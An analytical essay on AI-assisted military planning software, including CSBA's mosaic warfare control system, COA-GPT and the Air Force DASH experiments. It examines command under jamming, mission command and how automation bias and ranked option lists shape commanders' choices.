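Two companies, Raytheon BBN and BAE Systems, built ACK software. Raytheon BBN's version, ARAKNID, took part in the Air Force's second demonstration. ExecutiveBiz's *Raytheon Technologies Demos ARAKNID Battle Mgmt Tech for DARPA; Brad Tousley Quoted* includes the company's assurance that "a real person" ultimately makes the important decisions. BAE Systems worked with Carnegie Mellon University and Uncharted Software on a program that tracked the state of planned tasks during a live exercise and generated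 new options as conditions changed. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work* reported a $6.5 million contract for the second phase. Raytheon's contract, worth up to about $18.6 million, began in March 2019 and ran for four and a half years. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists it as complete.

### Software that drafts whole plans

ACK matched units to targets. More recent programs use large language models to draft complete COAs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several US examples, including Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model that Scale AI adapted for military planning in 2024. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe are testing Thunderforge, which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft began in March 2025. It drafts COAs and helps with wargames and theatre-level plans.

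The Army's own program is better documented. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) puts excerpts from doctrine into a language model's prompt so that the model can draft plans, called courses of action (COAs), without retraining. A commander supplies information about the mission as text and images, gets draft COAs within seconds, asks for changes, and approves one. Goecks tested the system in a militarized version of the computer game StarCraft II against an expert human player and other algorithms. In July 2026 the Army took the system, which it still calls a testbed, to Project Convergence, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California (DVIDS, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*).

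Park and colleagues, who work at South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, go furthest in replacing what the commander enters. Their system, which exists only as a design, takes the written order from higher headquarters as its input. A language model picks out the tasks, purpose, constraints and desired end state. It also lists implied tasks, which nobody has ordered but the mission requires. For example, a unit ordered to secure an objective may first have to secure the road that leads to it.

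Park and colleagues define implied tasks as those a commander identifies by his own judgment, but they use software to identify these tasks. This partly crosses a limit set by CSBA, which ruled out a control system that decides which tasks need doing. A commander could still remove an unwanted task from the list, though he might find it harder to notice a missing one.

The design also gives software the job of estimating the enemy's positions and plan. The software maps the enemy units that sensors have found in solid lines, then uses the enemy's doctrine and the terrain to guess where the others are and draws those in dashed lines. For example, command posts usually sit on high ground along the main line of attack. The software then works out the enemy's most likely plan, simulates the friendly COAs against it, and recommends one, mainly based on its probability of success. CSBA's officer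 would have known that the enemy estimate was her own guess. In this design, she would see the guess as a finished map, with the dashed lines as the main reminder of how much is inferred.

| System | What a person enters | What the software produces | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSBA's stand-in control system | Task orders, an enemy estimate and a list of usable units | Three COAs, each with a figure of merit | Wargames, published 2020 |
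| ACK | The effect wanted on a target, then a choice among options | Recommended units and a way of commanding them | Live demonstration, 2020 |
| COA-GPT | Mission information in text and images, then feedback | Draft COAs | Army experiment, 2026 |
| Design by Park and colleagues | The order from higher headquarters | A list of tasks, an enemy map and a recommended COA | Proposal, 2026 |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language | Instructions for uncrewed vehicles | Prize competition, 2026 |

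The Maven Smart System, which US forces already use, is moving in the same direction. ExecutiveGov reports that it is expanding from intelligence into force disposition, modeling and simulation. It also appears to have an assignment tool. An article reposted on SoylentNews (2026) describes Palantir's public demonstrations of an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" that proposes a weapons platform and munitions for each target. Matching weapons to targets in this way is a weapon-target assignment problem, and the system's users would have good reason to ask what its objective function contains.

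### Turning intent into fields

Military orders had fixed headings long before anyone typed them into a computer. The standard operation order that Park and colleagues reproduce has five parts, covering the situation, the mission, its execution, supplies, and command and communications. The headings make an officer state the time and place, and they let everyone find information quickly. The commander's intent goes under "execution", usually in a few sentences of ordinary prose. A human subordinate uses those sentences to interpret the rest of the order.

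An auction can account only for the factors in its formula. Suppose an engine fails on one of the evacuation ships and the departure slips from 4 a.m. to 9 a.m. A lieutenant who knew why the officer wanted the battery disabled would delay the attack or keep the battery under fire until the ships had gone. CSBA's task order has a context field that could be used to note that the ships are waiting. But if the bids depend only on distance, condition and chance of success, the units will attack by 4 a.m. as ordered, report the task complete, and become available for other work while the enemy repairs the launchers.

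A list of priorities also can't express how tasks depend on each other. If the ships can leave only when the battery and the radar are both out of action, the officer should send one unit to each, with X going to the radar, for a 72 percent chance of disabling both. If disabling either one would be enough, she should send both units to the battery, for a 98.5 percent chance of success, compared with 97.75 percent if she attacked both targets. Her tasks and priorities are the same in both cases, but she needs different plans. The standard objective function adds up the value of each task separately, so it is the same in both cases.

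Army researchers have run into a similar problem. In the DVIDS account, Amar Marathe, who manages COA-GPT, calls communicating intent to machines across a scattered team a major scientific hurdle. His team lets leaders draw on a shared map as well as type. A drawing can show a boundary or a direction of attack more clearly than a paragraph, but it is no better at showing why the attack matters or when to call it off.

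Language models could restore some of what the fields leave out, because they can process the sentences about purpose. But if the software still assigns units by a formula, the model has to turn a phrase like "keep our losses down" into numbers, which the commander may never see. People who receive a spoken order often repeat it back to catch misunderstandings, and software could serve a similar purpose by describing an order's consequences. Before assigning X to the battery, it could show the officer that sending Y instead would lower her chance of success there from 90 to 85 percent and raise her chance at the radar from 30 to 85. She could choose between those options in a few seconds, but would find it harder to enter the relative value of a radar.

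### Where a person decides

People make ten kinds of decision in CSBA's procedure, including those that come before the operation.

1. Engineers, and the officials who approve their work, decide how the system scores bids, in what order it fills tasks, and what data its models learn from.
2. The commander chooses the overall approach to the operation, within the intent of her superiors.
3. She decides what the tasks are, including where and when they should happen and what context to give. The design by Park and colleagues would have software infer some of the tasks.
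4. She ranks the tasks and states how much risk she will tolerate in each.
5. She lists the events that should make a unit report back to her.
6. She estimates the enemy's size and effectiveness, unless software does this too.
7. She chooses which of the reachable units the system may use. In a marketplace like ACK's, somebody also has to decide whether to lend units to a commander from another service, or to write the rule that decides it.
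8. She accepts one of the COAs, or changes her orders and runs the system again.
9. Her staff, or later the control system, sends the orders to the units.
10. After the operation begins, she responds to reports by changing the tasks, allowing the system to recombine units, or calling off an attack.

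## Who commands whom when communications fail

CSBA's procedure depends on messages at almost every step. A boat cut off by jamming can't send the commander a bid or receive a new order. Because Clark and colleagues expect heavy jamming, they want command arrangements to change with the state of the radio links. They call this context-centric C3 (command, control and communications), and under it a commander controls the forces she can communicate with.

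### Command that follows the radio links

Militaries usually decide who commands whom, then build a network to connect commanders with their subordinates. Network-centric warfare, a concept from the late 1990s, relied on a theatre commander who could see the whole area and talk to every unit in it. Clark and colleagues think that a capable enemy would make this impossible. They also argue that Pentagon communications projects have failed partly because each tried to support a command structure fixed in advance.

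Under context-centric C3, each unit needs a link to only one other unit, which relays its messages through the network. Software manages the network, trading off bandwidth, reach and delay to connect a commander to the units she needs for her tasks.

The control system, which has a copy on every unit, then divides the force into cells of units that can stay in contact with one another, each with its own commander. It leaves out units that are too hard to reach and keeps each cell small enough for one person to manage. It also keeps related tasks together where possible, because two commanders who can't talk to each other may set conflicting priorities. In the harbour example, the attacks on the missile battery and the radar belong in one cell if the ships need both out of action. These aims can conflict, for instance when a headland blocks the radio between the units best placed for each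 attack. Someone then has to decide whether to split the tasks or rely on a link that may fail.

Once units have their orders, they work on their own between messages. They use their sensors and a predictive model to estimate other units' positions and actions, and cells exchange data whenever a link returns. Clark and colleagues cite a Google patent for a driverless car that adjusts to the predicted behaviour of other vehicles. But a car can usually see the other vehicle and correct its prediction a moment later, while a boat may have to spend hours predicting the movements of units beyond the horizon. If another boat can make 20 knots and last reported an hour ago, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square nautical miles, and after three hours the area is nine times as large. The model can narrow this down if the other boat has kept to its plan, which is less likely if it went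 silent because of an enemy attack.

CSBA's wargames included jamming, but the organizers assumed that at least one unit in each mosaic force could periodically exchange messages with its commander and that translation software would let different kinds of radio work together. The organizers also divided the small units among the planning cells before play began, so the games did little to test how well software would divide a force among commanders.

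### What authority the software has

When a control system assigns a missile boat to one lieutenant's cell, it helps determine who commands the boat. The joint definition of command gives authority to a properly designated commander, and having a good radio link to the boat does not make an officer its commander. If the boat moves to a second lieutenant's cell, he needs some basis for ordering it to fire, and the first lieutenant needs to know that he no longer can.

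The authority to transfer a unit from one lieutenant to another could come from an order by an officer who commands both. Before the operation, she would state when a unit may be transferred, who would take command of it, and which units must stay with their original commander. The software would then apply her order, much as existing rules of succession determine who takes over when a commander is killed.

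Luzeaux, who advises the command responsible for modernizing NATO's forces, develops a similar idea for the alliance in *No Trust, No Command*. He treats operating with poor communications as "an alternate command regime" that planners should design beforehand. They would define several states, from normal operation to complete isolation, and specify for each the minimum data needed to continue, the authorities that pass to subordinates, and the limits on automated recommendations. Luzeaux also wants a record of who decided what, under which authority and on what evidence, which would matter a great deal if a borrowed boat hit the wrong target.

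Advance orders work best within a single chain of command. An army captain might be able to contact an allied drone whose government allows it only to observe, and the captain's own general could not lift that restriction. Even with a perfect radio link, the software would have to account for the restriction by leaving the drone's weapons out of the plan.

### Mission command and CSBA's objection

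Militaries already use mission command to let subordinates carry on without contact. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, trace it to the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, from a time when commanders could not send explicit orders throughout a battle. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, find more varied origins for the American version. US officers drew on Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, and after the Second World War on German units that had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front. Interest revived in 2012, after centralized control had struggled to keep up with events in Iraq and Afghanistan.

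Jensen and Kwon stress that the competence, trust and shared understanding behind mission command depend on education and shared experience, including map exercises and rehearsals. A captain who has trained with a colonel for a year may need only a two-sentence order from him.

Clark and colleagues accept that isolated leaders must act on their own, but argue that without a staff these leaders will plan badly or predictably. They propose the control system as a remedy. In a later Hudson Institute article, the concept's developers criticize the US military for treating mission command as a fallback for units that have lost contact rather than as the basis for command in general.

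The wargames only partly support the objection. In the third game, returning players on the traditional team let crewed units act more independently under mission command. This freed the team to think about the overall plan, and the gap between the two sides in the number of actions per turn narrowed. As its losses grew, the team had to pay more attention to tactics, and it spent so long planning the fifth turn that it had no time for the sixth. Mission command helped at first, and planning software might have helped later. But the enemy followed a script, so the games couldn't show whether a real opponent would have predicted the junior leaders' tactics.

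Hill and Niemi have almost the opposite worry. They expect junior commanders to vary widely in ability, so units left to themselves will diverge. Both concerns could be justified, since officers from the same schools might attack a hill in the same way and still disagree about which hill matters. The control system could vary the method of attack, but it would do less to resolve the disagreement, because each cell's commander writes the task orders.

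The software could also become predictable. If every cell uses the same scoring formula, an enemy who captures one boat could run that formula on its own estimates of American forces. Engineers could make the system choose at random among good plans, but it would then sometimes pick one with a lower score.

Conveying a commander's intent to software is harder than conveying it to a lieutenant. Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could express intent to a swarm of drones if the algorithm shared the soldier's reference points. The soldier would state the objective and purpose, with any limits and preferences, and might get back an estimate of the chance of success. They want the Army to build these reference points into a "living inventory" of data from exercises and decisions. No experiment supports the proposal, and records of what officers did in exercises won't always reveal why they did it.

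CSBA's design relies less on the software as long as each cell has a human commander, who can interpret the intent and translate it into new task orders. Uncrewed boats that lose contact with everyone have only their last orders and whatever the software can infer from the intent.

An officer who chooses among generated plans can still show initiative. He can drop a task, add one or postpone an attack when the situation changes, and these choices usually matter more than which boat goes where. But CSBA's wargames did not let players write their own plans, and that rule takes away some of the initiative that mission command is supposed to allow. A lieutenant who noticed a gap in the rocks that isn't on the map would have no way to make the system use it. Jensen and Kwon imagine a looser arrangement in a scenario set in 2028. An infantry company commander uses drone and satellite data to pick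 out the key ground and sends a platoon there, algorithms suggest ways to fight from it, and the platoon leaders refine the suggestions. CSBA's control system could work like this too if its users could edit the plans.

### Units under jamming in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence on units that lose contact comes from Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a US Army prototype that combines software, data and radios. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes vehicles carrying "hubs" with enough computing power to run applications locally when outside links fail. Other vehicles connect to these hubs.

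In one exercise, simulated jamming cut a squadron of the 4th Infantry Division off from the division's cloud. In *4ID Forges the Future of War* (Jackson, 2026), the squadron's commander, Lt. Col. Shawn Scott, says his unit could still follow the battle and carry out its tasks. When the jamming stopped, data flowed both ways again "seamlessly". Scott's account, published by the division's public affairs office, suggests that local computing works and the data can sync afterwards. It doesn't cover the harder case, in which the squadron and the division make conflicting decisions while disconnected.

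The Army tested the division more severely in May 2026 in Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) reports that the opposing side had 11 cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers. Exercise planners often just tell a unit that it has lost its radios, but these soldiers experienced real interference, except for GPS jamming, which the Army had to simulate.

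Partial jamming was more useful to the opposing side than a complete blackout. Soldiers who knew the enemy was jamming them turned on their sensing equipment. When the links were poor, they suspected a fault and spent time troubleshooting. The Army is developing algorithms to help users tell jamming from a fault.

Intermittent links are a problem for context-centric C3, which relies on software having current information about which units a commander can reach. A boat with such a link could move in and out of a cell every few minutes and get a different commander each time. Engineers could make the system wait before reassigning the boat, but a long wait would leave it without orders, and a short one would not stop the constant changes of commander.

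Army engineers also took part in Ivy Mass, using a device that fits into a vehicle's communications cables and imitates the loss of satellite or cellular links. Soldiers had to identify the cause and then switch to their alternate, contingency or emergency means of communication. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) quotes an engineer who said that reports of overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. The soldiers may have become more alert, but they also had far more interference to report.

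The war in Ukraine influenced these exercises. According to Breaking Defense, the Army had learned from it that units must spread out to avoid becoming targets, and the commander of the opposing force at Ivy Mass concluded that they should be "uncomfortably dispersed". He kept the units that transmitted most as far from the enemy as possible. Spreading out makes units harder to find, but it also lengthens their radio links, which usually makes them easier to jam. The division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, said that better technology would not solve the problem without changes in tactics.

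The Army later used NGC2 at Project Convergence in July 2026, a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin with about 10,000 participants. Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*, quotes Ellis calling the system "functional but not optimized". The Army plans to extend it to more units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps, though DefenseScoop (2026) reports that some parts may be dropped. The general who directed the exercise said in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that the technology speeds up decisions without changing how the Army fights. The units in these accounts lost their links but kept their commanders, so the exercises didn't test CSBA's proposal that software should regroup a force under new commanders.

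### A lieutenant out of contact

Suppose the officer in the harbour example puts a lieutenant in charge of the attack on the radar. The lieutenant is aboard a crewed patrol boat along the coast, with two uncrewed boats and a drone. The officer has ordered him to disable the radar by 4 a.m., when the two evacuation ships will leave, and has told him that the purpose is to get both ships out safely.

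At 2 a.m. her messages start to arrive late, and some are missing. The lieutenant's radio still works well with the boats nearby, so jamming seems more likely than a fault. By 2:30 he has lost all contact with her.

The control system on his boat now lists the units he can reach. One is a missile boat that was assigned to attack the battery and has lost contact with its commander. Before the operation, the officer ordered that a unit out of contact for 20 minutes could join the nearest cell, unless it was assigned to the battery. The software therefore doesn't reassign the missile boat, which continues towards the battery. Without that exception, the lieutenant could have used the boat in his own attack. The cell attacking the battery would have predicted that the boat was still on its way and counted on missiles that weren't coming.

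At 2:45 a ship's engine fails, as in the earlier version, and the officer postpones the departure until 9 a.m. The lieutenant doesn't get her message, and his screen still shows the ships leaving at 4 because the software is working from the old plan. Luzeaux considers a display more dangerous if it still looks complete after its sources fail than if it visibly degrades. He wants each piece of information to carry its age and a confidence level that falls over time. If the screen shows that the departure time was last confirmed at 2:20, the lieutenant has a reason to check it.

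The commander sends the drone to look at the harbour, and at 3:40 it shows that neither ship is moving. If he attacks as scheduled, the enemy may repair the radar before the ships sail. He changes the task order so that the attack will start when the ships move, or earlier if the enemy finds his boats.

The cell attacking the battery doesn't know about the delay, so it attacks at 4 as ordered. Keeping both attacks under one commander would have avoided this, but the radio links didn't allow it. Database engineers call a version of this problem the CAP theorem. When copies of a database can't exchange messages, they can't all keep accepting changes and stay consistent. If the cells had waited for contact before changing anything, the lieutenant would have had to attack at the wrong time. Cells that agree can also be wrong, since they may be using the same outdated information. Luzeaux gives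 a similar warning about data feeds that seem to confirm one another but depend on the same satellites.

Contact returns at 5:10. The software can merge the position reports by keeping the newest one for each unit, but that rule would be dangerous for orders. At 5 a.m. the officer thought the first attack on the radar had failed and ordered another to start at once. Her order is newer than the lieutenant's change, but she wrote it without knowing what he knew. If the software applied the latest order, his boats would attack about four hours too early. It should hold both orders until she and the lieutenant have spoken.

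Under a strict reading of context-centric C3, the officer would also regain direct control of his boats as soon as she could reach them. Her original order could instead leave him in charge until she explicitly takes back control, so that the boats don't change commanders in the middle of an attack.

### Choosing where control should lie

Hill and Niemi, who wrote their article at the US Army War College, regard mission command as one of several ways to command and object to treating any single one as the right one. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple would have fallen apart if men in the ranks had made independent decisions. Hill and Niemi want the person who best understands the situation to decide, provided the decision arrives in time to matter. That person might be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. They call this approach "flexive command" and base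 it on four questions.

| Question | Reasons to decide at a lower level | Reasons to decide at a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| What is the decision cycle like? | Decisions are fast and continuous, with many operations at once | There are few operations, and headquarters has time for each |
| How complex are the problems? | Success depends on local details that messages don't convey | The problem is new and difficult, and many experts could help |
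| How costly are communications? | Messages arrive late, garbled or not at all | Messages are accurate, detailed and on time |
| What would failure mean politically and strategically? | The damage would stay local | It could widen the war |

Context-centric C3 assigns command mainly according to communications, along with related tasks and the size of each cell. It does not consider who understands the situation best. When the links are good, it can put a large force under one distant commander even if a junior officer nearby would make better decisions. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* argues that uninterrupted communications and live drone video have already moved decisions to a higher level than they should be.

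When the links fail, the opposite error can occur, with a decision that has serious political consequences left to whoever is still in contact with the weapon. Hill and Niemi mention the naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, when a local mistake could have led to nuclear war. A superior can guard against this by withholding some authority in advance. She might allow the lieutenant to attack the radar at any time but not to fire on another country's warship without her approval, even if he has lost contact with her and the warship is in his way.

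Hill and Niemi also disagree with Clark and colleagues at CSBA about what automation will do to junior leaders. Hill and Niemi think groups of autonomous machines will act too quickly for a leader on the spot to improve on their decisions, so meaningful control will move up to higher levels. CSBA expects software to let very junior leaders run forces that would otherwise need a staff. The disagreement is partly about communications. In 2017 Hill and Niemi expected technology to keep giving senior commanders a better view of distant battles, while CSBA assumed that jamming would often block it. Ivy Mass fits CSBA's assumption better, although its most effective jamming left links working some of the time.

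Hill and Niemi describe flexive command as a "nascent concept" that makes few simple prescriptions. They don't say how to weigh the four answers when, for example, communications are bad and failure could widen the war. A commander has to settle that question before the jamming starts, because afterward she may have no way to tell her subordinates what she has decided.

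## Choosing among options a machine has drawn up

An officer whose radios work still has to choose a plan, but in CSBA's design, software writes all the options. She has a real choice if the plans differ in ways that matter to her, if she can see those differences, and if she can realistically reject every plan. Otherwise, she may still pick one, but the software has largely determined the decision.

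### What the players did in CSBA's wargames

Clark and colleagues set their three wargames around 2035. In the first, a US task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government fight off forces trying to overthrow it. In the second, a regional power was attacking US allies, and the players also had to rescue hostages and recover nuclear material. In the third, which was the hardest, the players had to attack a network of enemy radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

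Two US teams played each scenario with forces of about equal total strength. The traditional team planned by hand, using the kind of force the Pentagon already plans to buy. The mosaic team had many small units and each turn chose one of three courses of action that the stand-in control system produced. Game staff scripted the enemy's moves and worked out the results with a deterministic model, which always gives the same result for the same moves. This let them replay a turn afterwards with a different choice.

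According to the study, the mosaic players took to the software quickly and accepted most of its COAs "without significant question or analysis". They compared the three plans mainly by the figure of merit, although Clark and colleagues say it was not a true measure of what a force could do. They thought of the COAs as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time adjusting them, while the traditional team was still assigning forces to tasks and working out tactics. As a result, the mosaic cells planned faster, and their planning times varied less. In the third game, both sides chose a series of rapid attacks in many places at once, but only the mosaic side achieved its objective.

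Clark and colleagues caution that the three mosaic planning cells had more people in total than the traditional team, which may have let them plan more tasks, although a smaller team also has fewer people to bring to agreement. The games also had no live opponent, so they couldn't test whether the mosaic force's complexity would confuse one. They attribute the players' unquestioning acceptance of the control system's options to the system itself, which had no real modeling behind it and described the units so simply that players had little to examine.

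That explanation may be right, but a more sophisticated system wouldn't necessarily get closer scrutiny, because it would look more authoritative as well as giving officers more to examine. The study counts the quick acceptance as support for its first hypothesis, that commanders can come to trust a control system's plans. To find out whether the players' trust was justified, the organizers would have had to slip some bad plans onto the list and count how many the players caught.

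The players did question some plans. They doubted that certain units in unfamiliar force packages were necessary, and some wanted to break the packages up. Their doubts are awkward for a concept that uses software to produce novel plans. Because novelty drew the scrutiny, a conventional-looking plan with a bad assumption had a good chance of being accepted.

### The Air Force's experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested planning software with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The experiments are called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. After the first, in April 2025, AFCEA, a military communications association, quoted the officer in charge as saying that machine support had dramatically cut decision time and improved decisions.

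The second experiment, in July 2025, produced the thousands of ranked solutions that Collins describes. Six companies and an Air Force software team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. The developers watched crews work without help, then built and revised their tools. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

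Published estimates of the speed gain range from 16 to 400 times. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, gave the most concrete figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Operators took 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, and an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten. The software was therefore 120 times faster at producing a full list and 400 times faster per plan, which is the figure Breaking Defense (2025) used. The team's director, Col. John Ohlund, put the gain at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. All three figures cover only the time taken to generate recommendations, not the time a person then needs to read them.

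The quality of the recommendations was less impressive. Ohlund said the software made errors at about the same rate as people, which he thought notable after two weeks of coding. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, so a list of ten would contain about three that wouldn't work. Ohlund said fixing a single algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 percent. Claude gave the example of a bad plan that used an infrared-guided weapon under cloud, and he expected that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

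In the third experiment, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain and software tools each drew up whole courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the crews took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and valid.

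Ohlund listed many caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put the crews under stress. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages beforehand and forgot or misremembered some of the material. The company with the 97 percent score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance for its software in advance. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

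The comparison is also between the best tool and people in general, and the Air Force, which wants the software, did the grading. The result still matters for mosaic warfare because CSBA's lieutenant, cut off from headquarters and responsible for boats, drones and jammers he never trained on, would be in much the same position as those crews. He might well do better with the software's plans than with his own.

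The DASH percentages rate the plans, but CSBA's division of labor depends on the person who chooses among them. If an officer picks the infrared weapon on a cloudy day because it is at the top of the list, the valid plans lower down don't help. An experiment could measure how well operators choose by recording how often they reject bad plans and how often they mistakenly reject good ones.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a follow-on experiment in May 2026 that linked three tools. One identified objects in the incoming data, another matched them with available weapons and other capabilities, and the last generated courses of action. A captain said his team could finish five or six taskings in the 50 to 60 minutes that one had taken before. But if the first tool mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat, every course of action will be a plan for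 dealing with a missile boat, and an operator who compares the plans carefully could still sink the fishing boat.

An Air Force researcher said after the latest DASH experiment that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources, according to ExecutiveGov. The operator might use these to check the plans or take on more taskings.

### Following the machine's advice

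Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events when the computer failed to point them out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

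In the best-known experiment in a national security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and recorded whether they changed their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. How much people relied on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as highly trained or tested.

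The participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging a plan. But if officers follow the same curve, a short introductory course on the control system could do harm by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. Clark and colleagues call for more training, partly to make commanders more comfortable with such systems and partly to help them understand them. A course could easily make commanders more comfortable without improving their understanding.

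Expertise does not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others about 85 percent. All of them had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. The study is small and about medicine, but the doctors' position is close to the commander's, since both are qualified to judge the advice of a fluent and usually correct machine and have the authority to overrule it.

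Some people trust machines too little. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. An officer who rejects every unfamiliar plan loses the benefit of the software, so she needs to judge which plans should be rejected.

### How a list steers the person choosing

Software that lists options can influence a decision without recommending any of them, most strongly by leaving options out. A CSBA player saw three courses of action out of an enormous number, and couldn't choose a plan that the control system had discarded. Software can also widen a person's choice by listing options they wouldn't have considered. A staff sergeant at the July 2025 experiment told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, while a satellite might do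 the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The options that people like him wouldn't have thought of are the most useful ones on a list, but also the hardest for them to judge.

The order of the options also affects the choice. In *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan and colleagues changed the order of Google's search results and found that students still favoured the links near the top, even when the descriptions further down fitted the question better. A ranked list of weapons gives an officer the same cue, and she may have less time than the students to read to the end.

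A single score makes the cue stronger, because the officer can compare two plans without looking at either. The CSBA players did this with the figure of merit. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article on AI-generated COAs, warns against relying too much on numbers and recalls Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who tracked progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Unlike the body count, the figure of merit has no unit, so an officer cannot tell whether a gap of five points between two plans is large or trivial.

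Near-duplicates are a less obvious problem. If a program returns its three highest-scoring plans, they will often be almost the same, because swapping one drone for another barely changes the score. The officer then has only one real option. Duplicates can also bias the choice. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that people choose an option more often when the list includes a clearly worse version of it. Suppose plan A is fast but puts a helicopter crew at risk, and plan B is slow and safe. Adding a plan that is like A but slower makes A look better, even though A and B haven't changed. A program that fills up a list with runners-up can do this by accident.

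The last influence is how hard it is to reject the machine's plans. In CSBA's design it is hard, because getting a different plan takes new orders and another run while the battle moves on. An officer with three mediocre plans and little time will therefore probably take one. She might also have to explain a rejection to her superiors afterwards, which she wouldn't have to do if she had chosen the top-scoring plan and it had failed.

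### Three plans that fail together

Suppose the officer in the harbour example has all her units again and asks for plans to disable the missile battery on the headland. A satellite photographed its launchers in a quarry at noon, and her task order gives the quarry as the battery's location. The control system returns three courses of action (COAs).

| Plan | Method | Who is at risk | Estimated chance of success |
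|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two missile boats fire from the sea | Nobody | 0.85 |
| 2 | Armed drones come over the hills from inland | Nobody | 0.82 |
| 3 | A helicopter fires from behind a ridge | Its crew | 0.78 |

The three plans use different units, come from different directions and carry different risks, so she could have a serious discussion with her staff about them. But all three depend on the launchers still being at the quarry, and the launchers are on trucks. If there is a 30 percent chance that the trucks have moved since noon, the plans' chances of success are 0.7 times the estimates, or about 60, 57 and 55 percent.

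The commander might take plan 1 and keep the others as backups. If the three attacks could fail only for separate reasons, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (0.15 × 0.18 × 0.22), or 99.4 percent. But all three depend on the same assumption, which has a 70 percent chance of holding, so the chance is just under 70 percent. The backups add about ten percentage points to the chance of success with plan 1 alone, although they seem to remove almost all the risk.

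Suppose the control system also considered a fourth plan, in which a drone searches the headland before the boats fire. The system gave this plan a 75 percent chance of success, because the drone might alert the enemy, and dropped it from the list for having the lowest score. If the plan works equally well wherever the trucks are, its chance of success really is 75 percent, by far the best of the four. It beats plan 1 whenever the chance that the trucks have moved is above about 12 percent.

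Running the system again wouldn't help the commander much, because changing the priority or the tolerated risk would only produce new ways to attack the same quarry. She has to doubt the location, but every plan uses the same one, so comparing them gives her no reason to. In CSBA's procedure, she at least typed in the location herself and may remember where it came from. In a chain of tools like the one the Air Force tried in May 2026, software might have supplied it.

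### Human staffs filter too

Commanders have never seen every possible plan. Their staffs work out a few and discard the rest, and staffs have their own ways of rigging the list. Henry Kissinger joked that the classic set of options for a policymaker was nuclear war, present policy and surrender. Officers similarly complain about staffs that write the plan they prefer and add two weak alternatives.

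Comparing the software with an ideal staff would be unfair, because fewer than half of the human plans in the third DASH experiment were any good. A commander who chose among them was also choosing from a list of mostly bad plans. Clark and colleagues could add that human planners omit options for worse reasons than a program does, such as habit or what they think the commander wants to hear.

In comparing a human staff with a machine control system, I expect the number of plans each discards to matter less than whether the commander can find out about them. She can ask a major whether anyone considered searching the headland first, and he can explain why they dropped the idea. Someone on the staff who disagreed with him may also tell her privately. She can also tell the staff to plan the operation her way, which CSBA's rule prevented the players from doing. Different staffs also make different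 mistakes, while a flaw in the control system would be in every cell's copy.

Software could be better than a staff at some of this. It can keep every discarded plan and the reason for discarding it, and it can redo the whole plan in seconds on the assumption that the trucks have moved. But somebody has to ask for these features and build them, and building them doesn't improve a company's DASH figures on speed and number of options.

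### Remedies and their evidence

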